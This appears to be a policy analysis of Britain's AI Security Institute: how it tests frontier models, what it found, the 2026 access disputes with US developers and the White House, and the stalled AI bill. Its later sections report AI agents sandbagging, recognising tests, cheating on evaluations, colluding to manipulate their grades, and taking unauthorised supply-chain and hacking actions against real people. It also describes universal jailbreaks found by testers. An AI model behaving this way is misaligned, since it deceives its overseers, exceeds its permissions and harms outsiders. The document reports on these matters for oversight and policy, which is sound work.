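This answer has some merit. A British company that strengthens its defences before a powerful hacking tool comes out is safer, whether or not anyone had the power to delay the tool. But the MP had asked what would happen if advice was not enough. Testing a model and warning its possible victims still leaves the decision to launch with the developer.

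Voluntary testing has nevertheless achieved more than the word "toothless" suggests. According to DSIT, by the end of March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and signed access agreements with the major frontier developers. No law required the developers to cooperate. They benefit because the institute looks for weaknesses they may have missed and can draw on the government's knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks. A company would have little reason to send a new model to officials who couldn't test it properly, so the institute's skill has very probably helped it gain access to models.

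It is less clear how much the institute's money and staff have helped win companies' cooperation. Companies also gain good publicity from cooperating, and they may hope it will persuade Parliament not to legislate. The agreements don't show which motive mattered most. Companies' motives would matter if a test threatened to delay a profitable launch, since a developer that values the institute's advice might value being first to market more.

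The institute's expertise has also led people at the top of government to listen to it. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that the institute had written to him the day before, and read them two passages from the letter. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), published by one of the MPs who questioned him, contains the transcript. The institute's directors had warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but stressed their uncertainty. Burnham then proposed four principles to start an international discussion: human control at every level, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good.

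The letter was one of several influences on Burnham. He said that he had also spoken to other leaders and to the AI companies, some of which wanted governments to intervene. In September he had promised to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for its G20 presidency. Still, few research teams of this size can send a Prime Minister a warning and have him read it to Parliament the next day. Without such a team, a minister would have to rely mainly on what the companies chose to tell him.

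Expertise and money do not guarantee the institute access to AI companies or their models. In his principles, Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies to check how they manage risks. The institute could supply some of those experts, but a larger budget would not give them the right to enter. For 17 days in the autumn of 2026, American companies withheld new models from the institute at the White House's request, even though its staff and money had not changed.

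The case for more money is stronger for models the institute can test without permission. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published its trained numerical values, so the institute is limited mainly by staff, time and computing power. If it finds a danger, however, it cannot undo the release, because other people already have copies. It can still do valuable work by warning possible victims and helping them prepare, but it can do no more than that about a dangerous model from a company that ignores its advice.

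Resources can also depend on a developer's goodwill. The October package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute and will use AI to detect biological threats. HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which at full value would be twice the government's contribution. The lab does not judge those companies, so the arrangement may do no harm there. It would be much harder to defend at the institute, whose testers need to be able to report unfavourable results to a model's developer.

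### The lesson of the factory inspectors

The institute's staff would be no less important if it had legal powers. In October, Narayan drew a comparison with 1833, when four inspectors were responsible for thousands of mills, and said four were too few for the scale of the problem. Even if there had been only 2,000 mills, each inspector would have had 500 to cover, and visiting each of them once would have taken more than a year and a half at one mill a day, six days a week. An owner who broke the law could reasonably expect to get away with it for a long time.

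Staffing is less of a problem in AI, where only a handful of companies build frontier models and the institute has more than a hundred technical staff. Knowing what to look for is harder. The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, and an inspector walking through a mill could at least notice a child who looked too young. Finding out whether an AI model could help make a pathogen more dangerous requires knowledge of both the biology and how to draw out the model's capabilities.

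An authority with strong powers but no technical experts could demand a developer's internal test results and receive thousands of pages it couldn't assess. It would have to rely on the company's interpretation. If it ordered a delay, it would have trouble defending the order in court against the company's experts. It might also block a harmless model while letting a dangerous one through.

The Information Commissioner's Office already has a milder form of this problem. It has legal powers, but AWO doubted that it would protect the shop worker, partly because of its limited resources.

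## How the institute tests a model and what follows from a finding

The institute uses its expertise mainly for pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of models before their public release. Its staff then tell the developer and ministers what they found.

### What the developer hands over

Testers normally reach the model through an API, the kind of connection business customers use to send requests to a model and receive its answers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) explains that the institute tests "checkpoints", which are saved versions of a model that may differ from the one released to the public. Some arrive before release, and some have different safeguards.

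Testing a model with different safeguards can be an advantage. Testers need to know what a model could do for a criminal if it had no safeguards, and they can't learn that from a model that refuses every dangerous request. They can then test separately how hard the safeguards are to get past.

Testers also have incomplete access to the models. They often can't fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, although a thief who stole a copy could. They don't give every model as much computing power as it could use, and they don't always build special software to help it with long tasks. For these reasons, AISI warns that it may underestimate what models can do.

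### From tasks to a score

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises. Testers hide a short piece of text in a vulnerable computer system, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and retrieves the text. A harder test is the cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to complete a long series of steps, as a real attacker would.

Models answer more than 280 open-ended questions each in chemistry and biology, and write instructions for laboratory work. The institute compares their answers with those of PhD holders and has checked some of the instructions in a laboratory. Autonomy tests cover long software tasks, simplified AI research and the steps a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. To test safeguards, specialists pose as attackers and record how much work it takes to get harmful answers reliably.

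A model can fail a task once and succeed the next time, so testers usually run each task ten times and average the results. Much of this testing runs on Inspect, a free framework that the institute published in spring 2024. Researchers use Inspect to describe a task, give the model tools such as a web browser, run the attempts and grade the answers, sometimes using a second model for the grading. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Sharing the framework makes it easier for them to repeat one another's work, but the institute keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret, so outsiders can't fully check those results.

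Evaluations have no standard length. In one experiment, the institute's staff spent two weeks improving the software around a single model, which raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The developer sets the launch date and decides when to hand over a checkpoint, so it largely decides how much time the testers get. A rushed test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to find one that isn't there, so it tends to make a model look safer than it is.

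### What two years of testing found

These are some of the main measurements in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*:

| Area | What the institute measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Success at tasks suited to someone starting a career in security | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% |
| Software | Success at tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
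| Biology | Score on open-ended questions, compared with experts | 40% lower in 2022 | Up to 60% higher |
| Self-replication | Success at simplified steps towards copying itself | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% |

The biology figures are relative to experts' scores. Experts scored 38 per cent on those questions, so a model that does 60 per cent better scores about 61 per cent. A separate study is more informative about misuse because it measured what people could do with a model's help. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology procedure, compared with a group with only the internet. The self-replication result is less alarming than it looks, because the tasks were simplified and models did worst at the later stages, such as keeping a copy running on someone else's computer.

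The institute's testers also found a "universal jailbreak" for every system they examined, meaning a way round its safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. Getting past one model's protections against biological misuse took ten minutes of expert work, while getting past those of a model released six months later took more than seven hours. Some companies had clearly made progress, but more capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards. The institute concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into them.

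This is a serious weakness in a voluntary system. A criminal needs only one capable model with poor safeguards, so a careless developer can undo much of the benefit of a careful one. The public can't use the report to identify such a model, because the institute combined the results and left out the names of models and companies.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The institute does name models in some of its other publications. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, for example, covers a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

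The harder test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

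The simulated network had no staff defending it and lacked common security tools, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The model also began with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended business systems once it was inside, and said it could not tell how the model would perform against well-defended ones. The result is still worrying because many small organisations have weak defences.

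Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. Anthropic then gave the institute a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" may partly be luck. The "Cooling Tower" result is stronger evidence of improvement, because even one success shows that the model can finish the range. The model's name had not changed, but the first evaluation was out of date within weeks. A test result applies to one version of a model, so any rule that relied on testing would have to say when a developer must submit a new version.

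The institute has also had to revise its estimate of how fast models are improving at cyber tasks. It measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The exact rate is uncertain, partly because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so this set of tasks can no longer measure the best models properly.

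GPT-5.5, which finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, is the clearest case of a finding that led to a fix but still left doubts at launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute's specialists took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that would have unlocked the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not check the final version properly, and OpenAI released the model to the public.

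OpenAI's fix may well have worked. The company also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts, so the model's refusals were not its only defence. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. That objection seems right, and letting whoever finds a serious flaw test the repair would be a modest demand.

### When models recognise a test

Evaluations are useful only if a model behaves the same way during a test as it does elsewhere. A model may "sandbag", which means it deliberately does badly and so appears harmless. In 2025 the institute used automated software to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging. It found no model reasoning openly about doing badly on purpose, but in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

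The problem has grown since then. In April 2026 AISI ran an AI agent (a system that acts over many steps with little human supervision) inside a closed environment on its own research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. In July the institute reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. Cheating can make a score hard to interpret, because a model that finds a shortcut may lack the skill the test was meant to measure. Staff now have to read records of what a model did as well as count its successes, which takes more time.

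Testing can also cause harm. Later in 2026 AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's systems rely on). AISI itself reported the incident and strengthened its security. Even so, a public body whose experiments can affect outsiders should probably answer to someone beyond its own managers. This outside oversight would matter more if Parliament gave the institute the right to test models without their developers' consent.

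### Who learns the result and what it has changed

The developer needs the details of a fault to repair it. Ministers get advice, and the public sees what the institute publishes. The National Cyber Security Centre uses the institute's work on cyber threats when it advises businesses. The institute has also shared some evaluations with its American counterpart, including joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

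Parliament has no guaranteed place in this process. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, complained to the institute's director in September that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for confirmation. The committee is deciding whether the institute needs legal powers, so it has good reason to question the institute's staff.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, say that pre-deployment evaluations have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the testers find real problems, but it doesn't show how many of those problems developers fixed or would have found themselves. The growth in resistance from ten minutes to seven hours is also encouraging, but the institute compared two unnamed models that may have come from different companies, so the difference can't measure the effect of its advice.

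No company in these cases cancelled or postponed a launch because of the institute's findings. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release in April, but that was the company's own decision, and the institute does not claim credit for it in its account of the evaluation. OpenAI had a model of similar ability at about the same time and released it with safeguards. The two companies handled similar risks differently, and British law played no part in either decision.

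Findings have had a more visible effect on the people who might be attacked, whom ministers could warn without anyone's permission. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, ministers sent business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), warning that new models were becoming able to do work "that previously required rare expertise", such as finding weaknesses in computer systems.

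In July 2026 the institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of private models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months during most of 2025. An early warning about a private model therefore gives organisations perhaps half a year to prepare before anyone can download a comparable one, which is a short time for a hospital with old computers.

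### After a bad result

Suppose the institute's testers find, a week before launch, that a model gives dangerous help to people with no scientific training. They can explain the problem to the developer, suggest a fix, and brief ministers, who can call the company's chief executive. If the developer decides to go ahead, the institute can't delay the launch or require a fix. It can test a fix only if the developer provides the updated model.

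A developer could promise to wait for a satisfactory test result before releasing a model, but the institute's published summaries of its agreements mention no such promise. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as "voluntary collaborations". Its December 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind is a memorandum of understanding on research, a document governments generally use when they don't intend a commitment to be enforceable in court. A partnership with Microsoft, which began in May 2026, covers evaluating dangerous capabilities, testing safeguards and researching society's resilience. These agreements are useful for cooperation but don't amount to a licensing system.

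In October 2026 the government was still appealing to companies' sense of responsibility. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes Narayan telling developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Narayan also said ministers would legislate wherever necessary.

It is less clear how much control companies have over what the institute publishes. The institute can publish results on open-weight models without asking the developer. It has also published unfavourable results on private models. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. This suggests that companies do not block all unfavourable results.

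But the institute has no statutory right to publish what a company tells it in confidence, and its summaries of the partnerships don't mention a right to publish over a company's objection. A developer that felt badly treated could share less next time. Testers outside government face this problem too. When MPs questioned Burnham on 30 November, Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in another evaluator's publication about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The institute also needs ministers to be comfortable with what it publishes.

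The institute cannot impose a penalty, because Parliament has given it no power to fine anyone. A developer that ignores a warning risks bad publicity, worse relations with the government and perhaps a stronger case for legislation. Those risks may influence a company that cares about its reputation in Britain, but they are unlikely to deter one already planning to release a product recklessly.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

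The institute can also warn ministers about dangers that go beyond any one model, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in their four-page letter to Burnham. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. How far it would go was "highly uncertain", including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. Burnham told MPs that this prospect had come much closer in recent months. (Some press reports attributed that remark to the letter, but it was his own.)

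The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the directors as saying of existing safety methods that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

Much of their evidence came from the companies. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that summarises the letter, gives these figures:

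- OpenAI estimated that for each day a researcher works, AI agents under that researcher's direction do almost six eight-hour days of work. At the start of the year the figure was half a day.
- Anthropic estimated that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.
- METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated from internal company data that models were improving about twice as fast as a result.

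A lot of work by agents doesn't necessarily mean a lot of progress, and the first two estimates come from companies with an interest in seeming advanced. METR's estimate is more useful because it concerns the effect on progress and comes from outside the companies. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, cautions that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

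About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how reliable the automated checks are. According to the institute's letter, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 per cent of known violations when it monitored another model, and 51 per cent when it could see that model's written reasoning. These results don't show how many problems Anthropic missed, because they concern a different company's model, but they suggest that using one AI system to supervise another is a weak substitute for human checks. GPT-6.2 Astra also identified 85 per cent of test runs as tests, even though the testers had tried to disguise them.

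The letter included a case where supervision had already failed. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own grades. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

That attack was unrelated to a product launch. ai-monitor highlights the directors' point that companies use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. A pre-deployment evaluation can therefore take place after a model has done months of research for its developer, or not at all. The institute has begun to address this by testing, with the companies' permission, the systems they use to monitor their own agents.

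Burnham acted on the warning within a day. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and said the institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham asked the AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they could decline.

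## How access by agreement works and how it was interrupted in 2026

The institute has offered developers independent evaluation since 2023, and they have always been free to refuse. They share models because of promises they made at two international summits and in agreements with the British government. None of these promises gives the institute a right to test any particular model.

### What the companies promised

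On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies held a session on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the companies. China had joined the summit's declaration but wasn't part of this group. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the participants agreed to work together on testing "the next generation of AI models" for risks to national security, safety and society.

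In a press release, the UK government presented this as a shift in responsibility. Companies would no longer be the only judges of whether a frontier model was safe, because governments would help ensure that outside testing took place. Governments also hoped to invest in testing, share results with one another and eventually agree common standards.

The Bletchley understanding left almost all the practical details undecided. The companies did not settle which models it covered, how long before launch they would hand them over, or how much testers could see, and they did not promise to act on the results. A company that withheld a model would break no law and face no agreed penalty.

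The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it assessed its models and what level of risk it would regard as intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. However, each company chooses its own level and judges for itself whether a model has reached it.

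The Seoul commitments are much weaker on outside testing. Companies agreed to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", for example from independent testers or from their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the United States. Britain hosted the summit jointly with South Korea, but its institute gained no right to test American companies' models. An American company could show a new model only to American agencies and still meet the commitments.

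Agreements with individual developers come closest to a promise of access. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in February 2025 and OpenAI signed one in July. Google DeepMind's research memorandum followed in December. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda are statements of intent that also cover economic matters, such as the use of AI in public services. Neither is legally binding, so a developer that backed out would damage its relationship with the government but could not be successfully sued for backing out.

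### Models the institute tested late or not at all

Voluntary access began slowly. Politico reported in April 2024, nearly six months after Bletchley, that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the institute anything like access before a release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. By the end of that year, the institute had tested new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before launch. No new law had come into force, which is a point in favour of voluntary access.

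The first public dispute in Britain over the Seoul commitments concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model in March 2025 and published its first safety details about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments. The company replied that it was honouring them and that the institute was among the model's outside testers. The reply did not settle whether the institute had tested the model before launch. Nobody was responsible for deciding who was right, and the company's only penalty was bad publicity.

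Some developers, such as DeepSeek, have made no promise to the institute. DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul, and the institute has tested its open-weight models after release. Access can also end before testing is finished, which is why the institute could not properly check OpenAI's final fix to GPT-5.5.

There may well be other cases. The government has said how many models the institute has tested, but it does not publish a list of the launches the institute missed. The known cases are mostly ones that journalists or politicians happened to notice.

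### American control over access

In June 2026 the US government put temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that in effect barred foreign users from both (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The US Department of Commerce was concerned that people could get round the models' safeguards, according to Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026).

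In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had started deciding which companies could use new frontier models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a shift of power from technology companies to the government. A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approved companies' releases.

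In August, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. The public therefore couldn't check whether American policy treated a friendly government's testers differently from any other foreign user.

### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute. Business Matters, following the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release, and that American testing organisations did receive the model.

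Accounts differ on who made the decision. Kelly, also citing the Financial Times, wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that a White House order had prompted Anthropic to restrict access. Anthropic's launch announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said the company was working with the American government to include others, some of them abroad, as quickly as possible. This indicates that the government had a part in deciding who could have the model, but the announcement does not say that the government told Anthropic to leave out the institute.

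The White House explanation fits what an American official said later in the month, that the United States had the same policy for every new frontier model. It fits less well with the institute's testing of two other models. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the first week of September, although OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability as "critical". *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that the institute had also tested Mythos 5 while American limits on that model were in place. Either the policy was new in September or officials did not apply it consistently.

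Anthropic may also have had its own reason to hesitate before giving the institute the next Mythos model, though this is conjecture. A few weeks earlier, on 4 August, the institute had published its report on AI agents that took unauthorised actions during its cyber tests. Ticong counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer rejected the code. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its normal practice, and the model's cyber safeguards were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic responded by pausing some external cyber evaluations.

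The missed test mattered to more people than the few who could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explained that the two are the same model with different safeguards, and that Fable 5.1 was generally available. The institute's staff could try Fable 5.1 like any customer, but its safeguards block many of the cyber and biology tasks that would show what the underlying model can do.

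Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the launch, describes Mythos 5.1's cyber capabilities as the company's strongest so far. One test used known flaws in an older version of Firefox, without some of the browser's usual protections. Mythos 5.1 wrote a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5.

Anthropic did use other outside testers. METR examined the risk from automated AI research, and the company Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. That is useful evidence, though Trajectory Labs was working under contract to Anthropic. The institute's opinion of the new safeguards would have been valuable because it has a record of finding such jailbreaks. It could also have told British ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre what to prepare for, which is not a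 contractor's job.

### The White House request and its reversal

On 22 September, the day Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before other countries received the models, and justified the request partly on the grounds that "they're American companies". Politico's other source was a person familiar with the matter (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI,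 Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

The security argument has some merit. If a new model can find weaknesses in software that a government uses, that government has a reason to look for them before anyone else has the model. But Britain has the same reason to want early access, and an American review can take up all the time before a launch. The White House had asked for a delay, which can prevent a pre-deployment evaluation just as a refusal would.

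The table shows what is known about the main models involved.

| Model | Developer | Launch in 2026 | The institute's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | By June | Tested, despite American limits on foreign users |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | None before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Tested in the week of the launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Reportedly withheld |
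| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Reportedly withheld |

The evidence for the last two rows is weaker than for Mythos 5.1. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to the models launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed the link. Stan wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, giving Mythos 5.1 as the example, and De Zoete acknowledged that the institute did not have that model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI to Bloomberg, so it is unclear how far OpenAI complied.

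On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which summarises the Telegraph's story, American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Butcher, drawing on the same story, adds that Narayan had lobbied privately for the change and that the restored access also covered Google DeepMind. The original reports of the request had not mentioned Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner.

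The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. It doesn't measure how long the institute went without a given model. By 11 October, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days, so no later agreement could let the institute test it before launch.

Cooperation survived. On 23 October, Anthropic and the institute published separate analyses of the August incident. But the White House had only removed its objection, and the companies could still decline to cooperate.

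### Whether a law would have helped

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude from the episode that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. That seems right, because a safety check is most valuable when a model is new and powerful, and the American government had become most protective of those models. A later test can still find problems, but as Ticong notes, the institute loses the chance to test while a developer can still change its safeguards before release.

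Voluntary access turned out to depend on the US government's permission as well as the developer's, and British ministers had planned mainly for the developer's. A loss of goodwill among the companies doesn't fully explain the interruption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on governments to slow the development of frontier AI in the same month that the company's new model went untested in Britain. A company can sincerely want more oversight and still do as its own government asks.

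This gives some support to the opposite view, that the problem was diplomatic and a British Act would not have solved it. According to the Telegraph, the minister who restored access did so by persuading American officials. Parliament cannot overturn a decision by the American government. Trump has also argued that AI developers should largely police themselves, so his administration might have been less willing to help if Britain had been threatening American companies with penalties.

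American pressure came in two forms, and a British law would have affected them differently. The June restrictions were export controls, which an American company has to obey. A conflicting British duty would have left Anthropic to choose which country's law to break, and its headquarters and most senior staff are in the United States. The September measure was reportedly a request. If a company had a legal duty to let the institute test its models, it could have cited that duty, and the White House would then have had to drop the request or issue a formal order. That would not have guaranteed access, but it would have made it harder to cut off the institute informally.

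A law's effect would also have depended on which models it covered. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a duty limited to products on sale in Britain would have missed it. That duty could still have covered Fable 5.1, and through it the model that both products share. Unlike such a law, diplomacy can deal with a model that no British customer can buy, but it leaves the same American officials free to repeat their request when the next model is ready.

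Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making the institute less dependent on early access by having it help build a British industry of independent AI testers, which they say already supports 12,500 jobs. The institute could help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body could certify firms that meet them. This would give Britain more people able to examine AI systems. Public bodies could also make testing a condition of their contracts to buy AI. Private testers would still need a developer's permission to see a model before it went on sale, so the proposal would help least with the kind of access Britain lost in September.

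### Whether compulsion would cost candour

The best argument for keeping access voluntary is that companies now share things that a law probably wouldn't make them share. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government testers access to systems at several stages of development, including unreleased versions, along with internal security information. The testers could also see data about the classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests, while they tried to break the safeguards. Anthropic changed its defences because of what they found.

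Parliament could require a developer to hand over a finished model, but it would have more trouble requiring an engineer to mention on a call a weakness that worries the team. An engineer can do that safely when the institute's staff are only there to help. If the staff could fine the company, or a court could order them to produce their notes, the company's lawyers would want to approve every answer. The institute might then receive only what the law required, as late as the law allowed and with little explanation. It would lose the most information from the developers that currently cooperate best.

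Some loss of this kind is likely, at least at first. But the comparison is with voluntary access at its best, and a developer that takes safety lightly has no reason to be so open. Even with Anthropic, the institute never received Mythos 5.1, and the company's candour about earlier models did not help the institute judge that one.

A legal minimum wouldn't stop companies from sharing more, because developers would still want the institute's expert help. Banks have combined compulsory and voluntary cooperation for years. The Financial Conduct Authority requires them to be open with it and to tell it, without being asked, anything it would reasonably expect to know, and bank staff still talk to their supervisors.

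Air accident investigation is a closer comparison, because investigators need people to admit mistakes. Inspectors from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can require witnesses to give evidence, but their purpose is to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame, and the law restricts the release of what witnesses tell them. A pilot who is required to give evidence therefore has less to fear from being frank. Parliament could similarly protect what developers tell the institute and leave any punishment to someone else.

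A badly written law could still do harm. If it listed only finished models, a company might treat the list as the limit of its cooperation and stop sending the early versions the institute now receives.

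## The promised AI bill and the AI agent clause in the cyber bill

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By early December 2026 ministers had not introduced an AI bill. They had instead added a clause on AI agents to the cyber bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services such as hospitals and power supplies from cyber-attack. The clause would give the government powers to deal with an AI agent that has escaped control, but only in certain places and only after ministers have written further regulations.

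### The bill that did not come

The promise weakened within two weeks of the election. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for the coming session of Parliament, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The list of bills published with the speech did not include one on AI.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate the following year. He wanted to make the developers' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding and make the institute an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. Neither happened, and in July 2026 the institute moved closer to the Prime Minister instead.

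The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle now wanted a more comprehensive bill in a later session, covering copyright as well as safety. Adding copyright made the bill much harder to pass, because copyright rules matter to publishers, musicians and newspapers across the country, while testing rules affect a handful of companies. A dispute over AI and copyright had just held up another government bill in the Lords for weeks.

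### What ministers said instead

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a junior technology minister, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and that good regulation could "fuel fast, wide and safe development and adoption of AI". She did not mention the institute in her answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. That October a peer asked about binding functions and got much the same reply.

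MPs pressed harder in May 2026, in a parliamentary exchange republished by the site Westminster Brief. One asked whether voluntary commitments were enough when leading scientists were comparing AI's risks to nuclear and biological threats. Narayan pointed to regulation at the point of use, new powers over illegal content from chatbots, and the institute. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, said the institute's testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked where the AI bill was, Narayan replied that the government had delivered 75 per cent of its AI Opportunities Action Plan.

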